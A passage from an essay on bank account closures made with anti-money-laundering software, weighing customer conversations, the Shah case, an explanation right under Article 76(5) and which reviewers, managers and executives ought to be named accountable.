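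The reply is a good argument for the fourth reviewer, but a weak one for the other three unless they can contact the customer. A bank could test this by choosing half of its proposed closures at random and having reviewers speak to those customers before deciding. If reviewers kept 20 of every 100 customers they had spoken to, but only 5 of every 100 others, the conversations would have changed about 15 decisions in 100. Since a launderer can also tell a convincing story, the bank would then have to check documents to find out how many of those changes were right.

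Another reply is that a named decision-maker can answer questions. In *Shah*, Wigley spent six days explaining his suspicion in court and conceded that several of his reasons were weak. A bank can rerun its software with different facts, which it cannot do with a person's memory, but rerunning it does not show why the bank chose to rely on it. Shah had to sue to question Wigley, though, and still lost the case. Under Article 76(5), customers can get an explanation without suing, but the bank does not have to name the person who decided.

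Naming only the reviewer could also shift blame in the way Green fears. A reviewer who confirmed 200 closures in a day can explain what she read in each file, but she probably did not choose that workload. The bank should also identify the manager who set it and the executive who approved the software, so that a court or regulator can question them.
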